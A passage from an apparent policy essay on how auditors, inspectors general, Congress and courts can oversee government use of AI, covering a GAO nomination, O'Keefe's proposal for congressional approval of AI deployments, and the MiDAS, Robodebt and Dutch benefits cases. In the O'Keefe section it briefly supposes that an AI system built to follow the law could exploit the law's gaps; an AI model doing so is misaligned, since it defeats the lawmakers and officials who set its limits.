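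Dodaro's term ended in December 2025, and Brown has been acting head of GAO since. On 16 November 2026, President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of OMB, to lead GAO, according to *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role* (Rosenberg, 2026). OMB writes the AI rules that GAO audits and keeps the full AI inventory, so Ueland would be auditing policies from an office he helped run. OMB has also been among the agencies least willing to cooperate with GAO.

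TPM's *Dems Warn Trump Is Trying To ‘Ram Through’ His Ally* reported that Democratic leaders called the selection a sham and said Republicans had given them less than 24 hours to suggest candidates. Ueland promised at his hearing to oversee the administration and said, "I'm not here as a plant" (Heckman and Newhouse, 2026). He also said that he had hardly discussed the job with his boss, Russell Vought. His defenders can point to his long career as a Senate aide. A 15-year term would also free him from needing the president's favour.

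A Senate committee has since advanced the nomination. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, is keeping Ueland out of the Senate's planned group vote on nominees, so the Senate would have to consider Ueland separately (Heckman, 2026, *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee*). If confirmed, Ueland could serve until 2041. The new Democratic majorities could not easily remove him, because removal by joint resolution needs the president's signature or two thirds of both chambers.

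A reluctant comptroller general could not stop all awkward audits, since statutes require about half of GAO's current work. He would have more influence when an agency refuses to cooperate, because he would decide whether to demand the records formally and whether to sue. GAO has not sued under Brown either. But members of both parties have urged it to go to court over the withheld money, and the Supreme Court has suggested that nobody else may have the right to sue in that dispute.

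Inspectors general are closer to the evidence because they work inside the agencies. They have a legal right to their agency's records and can subpoena documents from its contractors, which could help when a supplier won't explain its model. But the president appoints those at the largest agencies and can dismiss them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 at once without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. That September a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful, but she did not reinstate the inspectors general who had sued, because the president could give the notice and dismiss them again. Since *Slaughter*, Congress would find it harder to give them stronger protection from dismissal.

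Inspector general offices still operate, and the one at the Small Business Administration criticised its agency's handling of AI as recently as September 2026. GAO relies on these offices. It limited its audit of the labour board to the period from 16 April to 25 July 2025 to avoid overlapping with the board's inspector general, who was looking into a whistleblower's allegations of improper access, according to the Daily Herald. Those allegations concerned events in March 2025, so if the inspector general drops the inquiry, no auditor will have examined the weeks the whistleblower complained about.

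## Legislatures: expert staff, committee powers and approval before use

Most audit reports end up with a legislative committee, which has powers that auditors lack but often knows less about the programme than they do. *Congressional Oversight Is Important* (Kosar, 2026) describes Congress as a principal and each agency as its agent. Congress creates the agency, gives it duties and money, and then has to find out whether it did what the law requires. The agency has the files and the staff who wrote them, while a committee has a few people who also follow several other agencies.

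The gap is wider for technical subjects. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees took their advice on science from the people who had thought up a programme and would spend the money on it. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues that for advice on AI, Congress often relies on industry lobbyists, the executive branch and a few outside experts, not all of them independent. When a committee asks about an agency's AI system, the lobbyist may work for the company that sold the system.

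### Patrols and alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, a 1984 paper by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, distinguishes two ways for Congress to watch agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, a committee inspects some of an agency's work, whether or not anyone has complained. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress gives citizens and interest groups ways to learn what agencies do, complain and sue, and members step in when someone objects. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that critics who accused Congress of neglecting oversight had noticed the lack of patrols but overlooked the alarms. In their view, members have good reason to prefer alarms, because much of a patrol's time goes to conduct that bothers nobody, while a member who answers an alarm helps constituents and gets the credit.

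Legislatures that rely on complaints to find problems need somebody who knows that something is wrong. AI reduces the number of insiders who know, and LawAI suggests that officials may hand their most controversial work to AI for that reason. It also reduces the number of victims who know. A veteran who gets no call from a clinician can't tell that a low score from a model was the cause. Even people who notice a harm may not report it if it is small. If a model wrongly takes $15 a month from each of 100,000 people, they lose $18 million a year in total, but few will complain.

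AI can also make some harm easier to notice. When DOGE cancelled the humanities grants all at once, nobody had to search for a pattern. Congress can therefore still expect to hear about harm that is large, sudden and obvious to the victim. To find other harm, it needs staff who actively look for it.

### The staff Congress has left

Petersen (2023), in *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, counted the people listed in House telephone directories. Committees had 2,233 staff in 1992, 1,947 in 1994 and 1,258 in 1995, after Republicans took control of the House. In 2023, they had 1,170, while members' own offices had 6,680. Petersen suggests that the House may have moved from collective work, including oversight, towards individual work such as helping constituents. Petersen and Wolanin (2023), in *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022*, describe a similar shift in the Senate. Congress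 kept the staff who respond to complaints ("fire alarms", in McCubbins and Schwartz's terms) but lost many of those who could look for problems themselves ("police patrols").

In *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About*, Lenhart (2026) blames the staffing shortage for shallow investigations, in which a committee sends a letter, issues a press release and holds a hearing designed to do well on TikTok. A serious inquiry into an AI system would need interviews, document requests and someone who could understand the documents.

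### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had an office for such work, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). It created the OTA in 1972, after Representative Chuck Mosher told the House that its members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, governed the office. Its panels included experts who disagreed with each other, and its reports set out options without recommending one.

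The office took most of a decade to earn trust, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026). By 1977 its founding director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking it over. The board then stepped back from hiring staff and choosing panels. In 1984 the Pentagon asked for a paper on missile defence to be withdrawn, and the office refused.

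OTA produced about 750 reports and other papers before Congress stopped its funding in 1995. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* lists the main criticisms that its studies took too long to be useful to legislators and duplicated work that others could do. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the office closed because too few members ever used it. These explanations are compatible, since members have little use for a report that arrives after the vote. But House committees also lost 35% of their staff that year. The new majority was cutting Congress's own expertise generally, so a more popular office might have suffered too.

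Other bodies took over some of the work of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). GAO published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, then opened a science and technology unit that planned to grow from 49 analysts to 140. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions quickly, but its staff of about 600 must cover every subject Congress deals with. OTA had offered deeper and more technical analysis than either, according to its own publication, *The OTA Legacy*.

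Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so it could reopen the office by funding it and appointing a new board and advisory council. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final spending act left the money out. In 2023 Senators Ben Ray Luján and Thom Tillis introduced a bill to revive the office, but it did not pass. On 29 October 2026 four Democratic representatives and one Republican, Jay Obernolte, introduced another, to create a Congressional Office of Technology. That bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

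According to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026), the new office would have to answer questions within two weeks and could employ scientists on leave from universities or industry for up to a year. The bill names no budget, and the latest request was for $6 million. OTA was spending more than $20 million a year when it closed three decades ago, not adjusted for inflation. The two-week limit addresses the old complaint that OTA was slow, but nobody could test an agency's model in that time. An office like this could help a committee decide what to ask an agency, but would have trouble checking the agency's answers.

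### How a committee enforces a subpoena

An agency can ignore a letter from a single member, but a subpoena is a legal order. The chairs of most House committees can issue one without the minority's agreement. If an official refuses to comply, the whole chamber can vote to hold them in contempt.

Contempt is hard to enforce against the executive. Congress once sent its own officers to arrest people who defied it, and the Supreme Court upheld that power, but neither chamber has used it since the 1930s. Criminal contempt can mean up to a year in jail, but the Justice Department has long refused to prosecute officials who withhold information under a president's claim of executive privilege, the right to keep some communications within the executive confidential. The House can also sue, but that can take years. Its Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in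 April 2019, and he didn't testify until June 2021, under a new president and a new Congress. House subpoenas lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, so an administration can often avoid complying by delaying until then.

When an agency uses AI, a supplier may hold some of the evidence. A committee could subpoena the company for the agency's contract, the agency's instructions to the model and the model's version history. A company can't claim executive privilege for itself, and a statute lets the Senate sue to enforce subpoenas against private witnesses but, in most cases, not against officials.

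The government can still intervene. In 1976 a House subcommittee subpoenaed the telephone company AT&T for letters in which the government had asked for its help with warrantless wiretaps. The Justice Department sued to stop AT&T from complying. An appeals court declined to rule for either side and pushed the two branches towards a compromise in which committee staff would see only a sample of the most sensitive papers. Suppliers may also hesitate to volunteer their logs to a hostile committee for fear of losing government business. Asterisk describes how the Pentagon retaliated against the AI company Anthropic by trying to label it a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

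### Money and reports

Congress can ban agencies from spending money on a particular purpose, and under the Antideficiency Act an official who knowingly spends money Congress has not provided commits a crime. Congress can also withhold money until it gets the information it wants. In the defence act of December 2025, it withheld a quarter of the defence secretary's travel budget until he gave committees unedited video of US strikes on boats.

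More often, Congress orders an agency to report by a certain date, as it did with the AI inventories. The statute requiring them sets no penalty, so the Small Business Administration lost nothing when it failed to publish one. Congress could make part of an agency's technology budget depend on a complete inventory.

AI weakens Congress's control over spending in one respect, because it makes some activities very cheap. If experts had been paid to read the humanities grants that DOGE put through ChatGPT, Congress might have noticed the cost or refused to fund it. An agency that already pays for a chatbot can run a similar test for almost nothing. To prevent that, Congress would have to foresee the use and ban it.

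### What the November 2026 elections changed

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with at least 258 of the 435 House seats, the largest majority since 1992 (Scripps News, 2026, *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992*). From January their chairs can issue subpoenas, call hearings, request audits and draft the spending bills. Robert Garcia, who is likely to chair the House Oversight Committee, posted "LAWYER UP" after the vote. The White House counsel, Will Scharf, warned him in a letter that the administration "will not be cowed by unlawful process", and Garcia answered that the committee would not be deterred (Skinner, 2026, *House Oversight Committee takes stand against Trump*).

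Executive AI may not be high on the committees' lists. *Democrats Vow 'Day One' Epstein Hearings if They Flip House* (Neukam, 2026) reports that in June Garcia listed as priorities the Jeffrey Epstein case, the Trump family's businesses and the cuts to the federal workforce. An inquiry into the cuts could lead to AI, since DOGE used it. Lenhart notes that Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, promised to check the executive but did not mention rebuilding the staff to do it. The Senate will have an early opportunity to rebuild its staff, because the Rules Committee resolution that authorises Senate committees to spend money and hire people runs only to 28 February 2027.

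New statutes will be much harder to pass. President Trump has promised to veto the Democrats' agenda, as PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026) reported, and with 258 House seats the party is 32 votes short of the two thirds needed to override him. Congress will therefore be better placed to investigate AI than to regulate it, except through the annual spending bills, which the president also needs.

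### The Dutch inquiries

A parliament can go further than Congress, because it can bring down the government. People had been raising alarms about the Dutch tax authority for years before the House of Representatives investigated the childcare benefits affair. Parents had complained, and the national ombudsman had criticised the authority in 2017. That year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, wrote a memo advising it to compensate one group of parents, but parliament did not see the memo until 2020. The MPs Renske Leijten and Pieter Omtzigt kept asking questions, even though Omtzigt's party was in the governing coalition.

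In November 2020 a Dutch parliamentary committee questioned officials and ministers, including the prime minister, Mark Rutte, under oath. Its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, came out in December, and the government resigned four weeks later. A longer inquiry into fraud policy, which had parliament's full investigative powers, reported in February 2024. Both inquiries blamed parliament and the courts as well as ministers.

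After the first inquiry, the government also agreed to send parliament the official advice behind its decisions. The Dutch constitution obliges ministers to give any MP the information he or she requests unless this would harm the interests of the state. Ministers had still withheld their officials' internal advice, much as American agencies do under the deliberative process privilege.

Even so, Rutte also led the next government. A Dutch parliamentary inquiry also needs a majority, so the governing parties can usually block one they don't want. Germany's constitution lets a quarter of parliament's members force an inquiry, which is a better rule for investigating a government that has a loyal majority.

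The parents knew they had been harmed, because the tax authority demanded money back, but they didn't know that a risk model had helped select them for checks. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection regulator found that the model had treated lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The complaints exposed the injustice first and the software only later, after it had been in use for years.

### O'Keefe's proposal for approval before use

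Cullen O'Keefe, who co-wrote LawAI's research agenda, argues in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026) that Congress should examine the most dangerous AI systems before an agency uses them. The paper compares this to the Senate's power to confirm department heads. The Senate doesn't confirm lower officials because there are too many of them and each can do only limited damage. But if a few AI systems could do most of a department's work, their design would matter at least as much as the choice of its head.

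Under O'Keefe's plan, Congress would start by naming "Protected Use Cases". He suggests criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the use of the military inside the country. Abuse in these areas could threaten the constitutional order, and a later remedy is often inadequate. Many agencies would have no protected uses.

A statute would then bar AI from those uses unless Congress had explicitly allowed it. The Posse Comitatus Act similarly bans the army from enforcing domestic law without express authority. Officials who deliberately broke the AI ban, and suppliers who deliberately helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. The statute would permit some things from the start, probably including narrow AI tools unlikely to displace many officials. It would also let agencies build and test prototypes, with a generous budget so that suppliers would take part despite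 the risk of rejection.

When a system was ready, the president would submit a proposal to Congress. It would describe the models and safeguards, give the test results, and specify who could use the system, for what, and which later changes the agency could make without asking Congress again. Congress could amend these terms, add an expiry date or reporting duties, and vote. If both chambers passed the bill and the president signed it, the agency could use that system, but the ban would still apply to all others.

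A new Congressional AI Research Office would analyse the proposals. It would have separate majority and minority staff, shared staff, and staff cleared to work on classified systems. The majority would get more money, but the minority would have strong protections. A comparable U.S. Senate rule has guaranteed the minority at least a third of each committee's staff funds since 1977.

O'Keefe prefers that legislatures approve particular systems rather than rely on general rules, because no legislature can foresee every choice a designer makes. An AI system built to follow the law could still exploit the law's gaps. Legislators could ask how a particular system behaves where the law has gaps, as they ask a nominee about past conduct.

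### Why the approval has to be a statute

*INS v. Chadha* (1983) prevents Congress from taking the simpler route of letting a committee approve each system. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge allowed him to remain in the United States. A statute let either chamber of Congress cancel such decisions, and in 1975 the House cancelled his by a simple resolution. The Supreme Court held that Congress could change his legal rights only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the president. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court ruled that Congress can't give the power to carry out a law to an official it can remove. O'Keefe's research office could therefore advise on a system but not license it.

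After *Chadha*, Congress can generally permit an activity and pass a new law if it dislikes the result, or generally forbid it and pass a new law to allow an exception. The choice determines who benefits when Congress does nothing. If an agency may use AI freely, a president who likes a system can veto a bill to stop it, and Congress then needs two thirds of both chambers to override the veto. Under O'Keefe's ban, the president needs a majority in each chamber before an agency can use a system, and either chamber can refuse by not voting.

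### A system that finds suspects

O'Keefe imagines an AI system that merges information the government already holds with purchased data, public camera footage and material from the internet. It looks for possible crimes, obtains warrants and decides whether to recommend prosecution. To see why this worries him, suppose, with invented numbers, that it searches records on 200 million adults and finds a possible offence by 1% of them, or 2 million people. Many of these offences are minor, such as exaggerating income on a mortgage application. Prosecutors can bring only 20,000 cases, so they must choose one person in every 100.

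If 10,000 activists who oppose the president were as honest as everyone else, the system would flag about 100 of them. Prosecutors who ignored politics would charge about one of those 100. A vindictive official could charge them all, and every charge might be true. They would make up only 0.5% of the year's cases. An activist could argue that the government had singled her out, but under *United States v. Armstrong* (1996) she would need some evidence that prosecutors had not charged similar people before a judge would order the government to hand over its files, and the list of those people would be inside the system.

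Under O'Keefe's scheme the Justice Department could build and test this system, but not use it to investigate anyone. The department would brief the committees during development and then submit the design. The minority's analysts could run the same test records twice, changing only the person's political donations, and see whether the ranking changed. Congress might then limit the system to serious crimes, exclude mortgage applications, require a log of every search by name, and order prosecutors to record why they chose each case. It might let the department fix security faults but require a new law before the department could add another source of data. The approval could expire after two years, or become void if the department stopped keeping the log.

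The plan's exceptions for narrow AI and for testing are both weak points. The department might split the system into a face matcher, a tool that links records and a program that ranks leads, and call each one narrow. It might also run a "test" on real people for years. O'Keefe says that Congress must define testing carefully and considers this manageable. Defining narrow AI so that a determined agency can't get around the definition looks harder, so Congress would probably need to judge tools by what they do together.

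### Objections

O'Keefe calls gridlock perhaps the most compelling objection, since his plan asks a divided and unpopular Congress to make careful technical judgments. He replies that it is hard to see how automating the executive could end well without more aggressive oversight. He adds that early Congresses set troop numbers and even daily rations, and that Congress is still closely involved in big defence purchases. These precedents show that members can make detailed decisions when they want to, but it is less certain that they would. Bills known as the REINS Act, which would require Congress to approve every major regulation before it took effect, have passed the House several times since 2011 but never the Senate.

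The ban would also slow the government down, and some delays would lead to deaths if the system could have found a kidnapper. O'Keefe proposes keeping the list of protected uses short, permitting testing, and approving routine changes in advance. Advance approval works for a better user interface but less well for a new version of the model, which can behave differently. Congress could deal with that by approving a set of tests that every version must pass.

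Members might vote by party. A majority loyal to the president could approve every system he sent, and a hostile one could reject them all. The minority's own analysts would at least put a system's faults on the public record. As long as the Senate keeps its 60-vote threshold for most bills, a system would usually need some support from both parties, which would make abuse harder but also worsen gridlock. O'Keefe concedes that the new office is unlikely to "wake Congress from its current slumber", but thinks it could be a necessary first step.

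He says least about how the ban would become law. A president who wanted such systems would have good reason to veto it, and might also argue after *Slaughter* that the choice of tools for prosecuting crime belongs to the president. But Congress passed the Posse Comitatus Act in 1878 as part of a bill to fund the army. A ban on a few protected uses could pass the same way, in a defence or spending bill that the president can't easily refuse, and the new majority will write the next of those bills.

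## Speed and volume: when review comes after the harm

O'Keefe's ban would cover only a few dangerous uses of AI. For the rest, an agency can switch a system on and leave people to challenge the results later. Speed is a problem because the agency may finish before a court can stop it. Volume is a problem because the agency may make more wrong decisions than people will ever appeal, even if it takes years to make them. Faster judges would help with speed but do little about volume, because most of the people harmed never come before a judge.

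LawAI worries mainly about speed. It expects AI to let the executive act before courts can issue an injunction. Victims would have to seek remedies afterwards, and these are especially hard to get from the federal government. But three of the worst known failures of automated government, in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands, came from the volume of decisions, and all three lasted long enough for a court to intervene.

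### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency switched on MiDAS, a roughly $50 million system that decided, among other things, whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the software looked for discrepancies in people's records, sent them questionnaires, made the decision and then collected the money from their wages and tax refunds. It followed logic trees, which are fixed sequences of questions in which each branch leads to a set result. According to the appeals court opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* (FindLaw), people were found to have committed fraud if they failed to return the questionnaire or ticked certain answers.

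People had 30 days to protest, but the state auditor found that the agency's notices were so poor that many could not appeal in time, according to OPEN MINDS's *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). MiDAS also re-examined claims going back to 2007, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*, so a notice could concern benefits that someone had stopped receiving years earlier.

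The agency turned off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later rechecked them. State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, and people had not appealed the other 62,784. Among the unappealed cases, the agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had decided by itself and 44% of the 22,589 that investigators had worked on. The investigators' work probably accounts for some of the difference, although the software may have sent them different kinds of cases.

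Altogether the agency withdrew about 44,000 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Most of the people accused had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. Intent mattered because Michigan could add a penalty of up to four times the overpayment for fraud.

Lawyers for the claimants exposed the problem when they found that the state had no evidence for its accusations (Carr, 2024). The state auditor reported in February 2016, after the automatic findings had stopped, that fraud findings had survived only 8% of appeals. The appeals backlog had peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015 (FOX 17, 2016), although most of these probably concerned other disputes.

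The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million, but compensation for the wider harm took much longer. A class action began in 2015 and reached the state's Supreme Court twice. In 2019 the court limited it to people from whom the state had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, because state law allows only six months to give notice of such a claim (State of Michigan, 2022). The state eventually agreed to pay $20 million. A judge approved the settlement, which covered about 3,200 people, in January 2024 (Bridge Michigan, 2024). That is roughly $6,000 each before lawyers' fees, but the settlement reached only 8% of the 40,000 or so people MiDAS had wrongly accused, by Carr's figure.

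A separate federal lawsuit was less successful. The judge refused to let it proceed as a class action, which left four plaintiffs. In 2023 the appeals court held that two of the agency's supervisors were immune because no earlier case had clearly established that MiDAS's questionnaires and notices violated the Constitution.

### Robodebt

Australia's scheme relied on even simpler arithmetic. The government took a person's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with what she had reported each fortnight while on benefits. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six. The software would assign her A$500 of income every fortnight, including the fortnights when she had truthfully reported no income, and calculate that the government had overpaid her. If she couldn't explain the difference, the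 government treated the supposed overpayment as a debt.

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them (Federal Court of Australia, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, 2026). Officials had received legal advice in 2014 that the income averaging behind these demands would be illegal (The New Daily, 2023).

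The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). People appealed to a tribunal that can replace an official's decision with its own. The Canberra Times reported 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied that debts based on averaging were accurate. In March 2017 tribunal member Terry Carney ruled that the method was unlawful, and he did so four more times that year. The department rejected his reasoning but did not appeal, and it went on using averaging for everyone else. Carney's rulings stayed private, whereas an appeal would have moved the cases to a level of the tribunal that publishes its decisions.

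The official who managed the department's appeals branch later said that its 400 staff could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year. That is about 33 decisions per person. Reading was not the real obstacle, since one summary of Carney's ruling would have been enough.

Robodebt ended soon after people took it to the Federal Court. In 2019 Legal Aid lawyers sued on behalf of Madeleine Masterton, and the government cancelled her debt, so the court no longer had a reason to rule. They sued again on behalf of Deanna Amato, and that November the government conceded that her debt was invalid. It also stopped raising debts based on income averaging alone, and lawyers filed a class action the same month.

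The first settlement, in 2021, gave people A$112 million on top of refunds. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia found little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and remarked that "a stuff-up (even a massive one)" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, then uncovered documents that the court had not seen. The claimants' lawyers reopened the case and added a claim for misfeasance in public office, which means deliberate or reckless abuse of official power.

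The government agreed to a new settlement in September 2025, and the court approved it in June 2026. It provides A$475 million in compensation and covers relatives who became mentally ill after a death connected to a Robodebt. About 125,000 people will share the money, The New Daily (2026) reported, far fewer than the 433,000 who received unlawful demands. Robodebt has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion in all. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people who want an individual assessment should start to receive their money in mid-2028, 13 years after Robodebt began.

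The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and that the government consider a body to audit them. It also wanted senior officials to be told about important tribunal rulings. Even so, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) reports that in October 2024 the Department of Social Services announced it would review another group of debts using its own reading of the law, despite a tribunal decision that cast doubt on its method.

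### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority trained a risk model on past cases and used it from 2013, but only to select whom to check. Officials and judges caused most of the damage. If a parent had failed to pay a small part of her share of the childcare costs, the authority could demand the whole year's benefit back, often tens of thousands of euros.

Parents appealed, but until October 2019 the Council of State accepted the authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law, so more appeals would have helped very little. The lawyer Eva González Pérez, who represented several hundred families, and reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws did much to expose the affair before parliament held its inquiries. The government then promised each victim at least €30,000, and by 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

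### What these systems imply for AI

Each of the three governments harmed tens of thousands of people without modern AI. MiDAS followed fixed rules, Robodebt relied on division, and the Dutch model was an older kind of machine learning. A law that covers only AI would have missed the first two, and the US inventory rules would probably miss them today.

Today's models could have avoided some of these errors. A language model can read payslips, or a letter explaining why someone left a job, which MiDAS could not do. But a better system can still harm more people if the agency uses it more widely. If the error rate falls from 4% to 1% while decisions increase from one million to ten million, mistakes rise from 40,000 to 100,000.

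Mistakes may also become harder to recognise. People who have worked irregular hours can see what is wrong with averaging a year's pay, and once a court had rejected that method, the government could find every debt that relied on it. A language model might misread one letter in 50 for no obvious reason, so its victims would have much less in common and be harder to find.

### A million decisions

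Suppose an agency makes 1,000,000 automated decisions and 4% of them, or 40,000, are wrong. If 5% of the people affected by those errors appeal, a court sees 2,000 of the mistakes and the other 38,000 stand. Based on Michigan's figures, 5% seems a realistic guess.

Some people whose cases were decided correctly will also appeal. If 1% of those 960,000 people do, they add 9,600 cases, and judges will find a mistake in 2,000 of 11,600 cases, or 17%. Without knowing who chose to appeal, nobody could work out the true error rate of 4% from that figure.

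If an auditor instead checks a random sample of 1,000 decisions, about 40 will be wrong, and the estimated error rate will be accurate to within about 1.2 percentage points, 19 times out of 20. (The margin is 1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 1,000).) The agency would know it had probably made between 28,000 and 52,000 mistakes. At three hours per case, reviewing the sample takes 3,000 hours and deciding the appeals takes 34,800. With ten million decisions, the appeals would take ten times as long, but a sample of 1,000 would still be enough to estimate the error rate. The auditor could also draw the sample in the first month, before most of the harm.

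The sample by itself corrects only about 40 decisions. Someone has to look for a common cause among them and then search the agency's logs for other people it affected. A 4% error rate also does not prove that a system is unlawful, since officials make mistakes too. Claimants therefore still need the right to appeal. Robodebt would not have needed a sample, because the fault lay in the legal rule and a single published ruling binding the department could have settled it.

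American agencies already use samples to support claims against other people. Medicare's contractors check some of a doctor's bills, calculate the share that was wrong and apply that share to all the bills when they demand repayment, and courts have allowed it. In 1996 an appeals court upheld compensation for nearly 10,000 victims of Ferdinand Marcos, the former Philippine president, based partly on a random sample of 137 claims. The Supreme Court has since become more sceptical of calculating individual awards this way, but that objection is much weaker when a judge only wants to know how often a system fails.

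### Injunctions, class actions and *Trump v. CASA*

A judge can act before trial without understanding everything about the system. To get a preliminary injunction, plaintiffs mainly have to show that they will probably win and that they will otherwise suffer harm that a later judgment can't repair. Individual grantees in the humanities case won one about three months after the termination letters. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, and it normally lasts up to 14 days.

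Losing money usually doesn't count as irreparable harm, because a court can award it later. But the APA doesn't provide for damages, so some judges treat losses that plaintiffs could never recover from an agency as irreparable. Someone who misses the rent because a model cut her benefit has an even stronger argument, since repaying the benefit later won't undo an eviction.

An injunction normally protects the people who sued. Until June 2025, judges often went further and blocked a policy for everyone in the country, as several did when President Trump ordered the government to deny citizenship to some children born in the United States. That month, in *Trump v. CASA*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that such universal injunctions probably exceed the power Congress gave the federal courts. A judge may give the plaintiffs complete relief, but may not go beyond that to protect people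 who did not sue. The Court did not decide whether judges can still set aside an agency's rule for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act.

*CASA* also left class actions available. Lawyers filed new ones within hours, and 13 days later a judge in New Hampshire blocked the citizenship order for a provisional class of babies. *CASA* therefore made less difference than it first seemed for a famous policy with many organised opponents. It matters more when software makes the decisions, because the victims may not know about one another. Class members must also share a question that the court can answer for all of them at once. That requirement is easy to meet if an agency gave a model one unlawful instruction, but if the model makes scattered mistakes, the government will argue that every case is different.

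Social Security once used an unpublished policy to deny benefits to people with severe mental illness. In *Bowen v. City of New York* (1986), the Supreme Court let the class action include people who had missed the 60-day deadline to sue, because the secret policy had kept them from knowing they had a case. People who learn years later that a hidden model misjudged them could make the same argument.

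### Courts under load

The surge in immigration detention cases is the clearest recent example of too many decisions reaching US courts. In July 2025 the administration began to deny bond hearings to people who had entered the country illegally, even decades earlier. Detainees filed habeas corpus petitions, which ask a judge to rule on whether the government may hold them. ProPublica counted more than 18,000 petitions between January 2025 and early February 2026. Reuters counted more than 4,400 rulings since October 2025 that the government was holding people unlawfully. The government still applied the policy to others, much as Australia had ignored its tribunal. Some judges struggled to enforce even individual orders. In January 2026 the chief federal judge in Minnesota listed 96 orders that the immigration agency had violated in 74 cases.

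Lower-court judges could not block the policy for all detainees at once, because the Supreme Court held in 2022 that an immigration statute bars them from issuing class-wide injunctions against the way the government carries out its detention rules. A California judge certified a nationwide class in November 2025 and declared the policy unlawful, but the government kept applying it and people kept filing their own petitions. The government's legal argument was serious enough that the appeals court covering Texas accepted it in February 2026.

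AI probably had little to do with this surge. The administration changed its interpretation of a statute and detained more people. Immigration officers use software to find people to arrest, which may have added to the numbers, but the petitions mostly concerned the new rule on bond. An AI system that made small mistakes would probably produce far fewer cases per victim than detention does.

Australia's tribunal was also overloaded, though AI contributed little to the load. From July 2023 to May 2024 it received nearly 27,000 applications about decisions by the Department of Home Affairs, mostly on visas, and finished about 22,000. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the median Home Affairs case took 127 weeks, compared with 16 weeks for cases about the agency that pays benefits.

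### Whether courts are too slow

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that courts answer legal questions about AI agents slowly and after the fact, and they cite Robodebt as an example of large-scale harm without adequate legal control. Robodebt only partly supports their argument, because most of the delay came before anyone had taken the issue to a court whose ruling would bind the government.

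Courts can move very fast when a case reaches them in time. On 27 January 2025 the White House ordered a freeze on federal grants and loans, starting at 5 p.m. the next day. Charities sued, a judge paused the freeze minutes before the deadline, and the White House withdrew the order on 29 January. In April 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the government not to deport a group of Venezuelans held in Texas under an 18th-century wartime law, a day after their lawyers asked for help. The following month the Court held that judges may temporarily protect a proposed class before deciding whether it meets the requirements for a class action.

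Even a ruling made within hours can come too late. In March 2025 a federal judge in Washington barred deportations under the same law the day lawyers sued, but planes carrying more than 200 people, more than 130 of them deported under that law, landed in El Salvador that night.

In all these cases the plaintiffs knew what was about to happen, had lawyers ready and could point to a legal fault without seeing any internal documents. People whose claims are among 50,000 that a system rejects in an afternoon get no such warning. But a court can reverse 50,000 rejections more easily than a deportation, so speed is most dangerous when the act is irreversible. Military strikes that software helps to choose are the extreme case, because a court is unlikely to hear about one beforehand.

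For less urgent decisions, the law can make the agency wait. The Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that officials must offer a hearing before they stop someone's welfare payments. When the IRS says that someone owes more income tax, it must usually give her 90 days to go to the Tax Court, and it can't collect the disputed amount until the case is over. The agency has to wait just as long when software makes the decision in a second. Michigan also gave people 30 days to object, but the deadline applied even if they hadn't understood the letter.

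## Courts, auditors and legislators using AI themselves

A waiting period helps only if someone uses it to examine the decision. Auditors, law clerks and committee staff have far more to read than they can manage, and many now use AI to get through it. How much they need to trust the AI depends on what they ask it to do.

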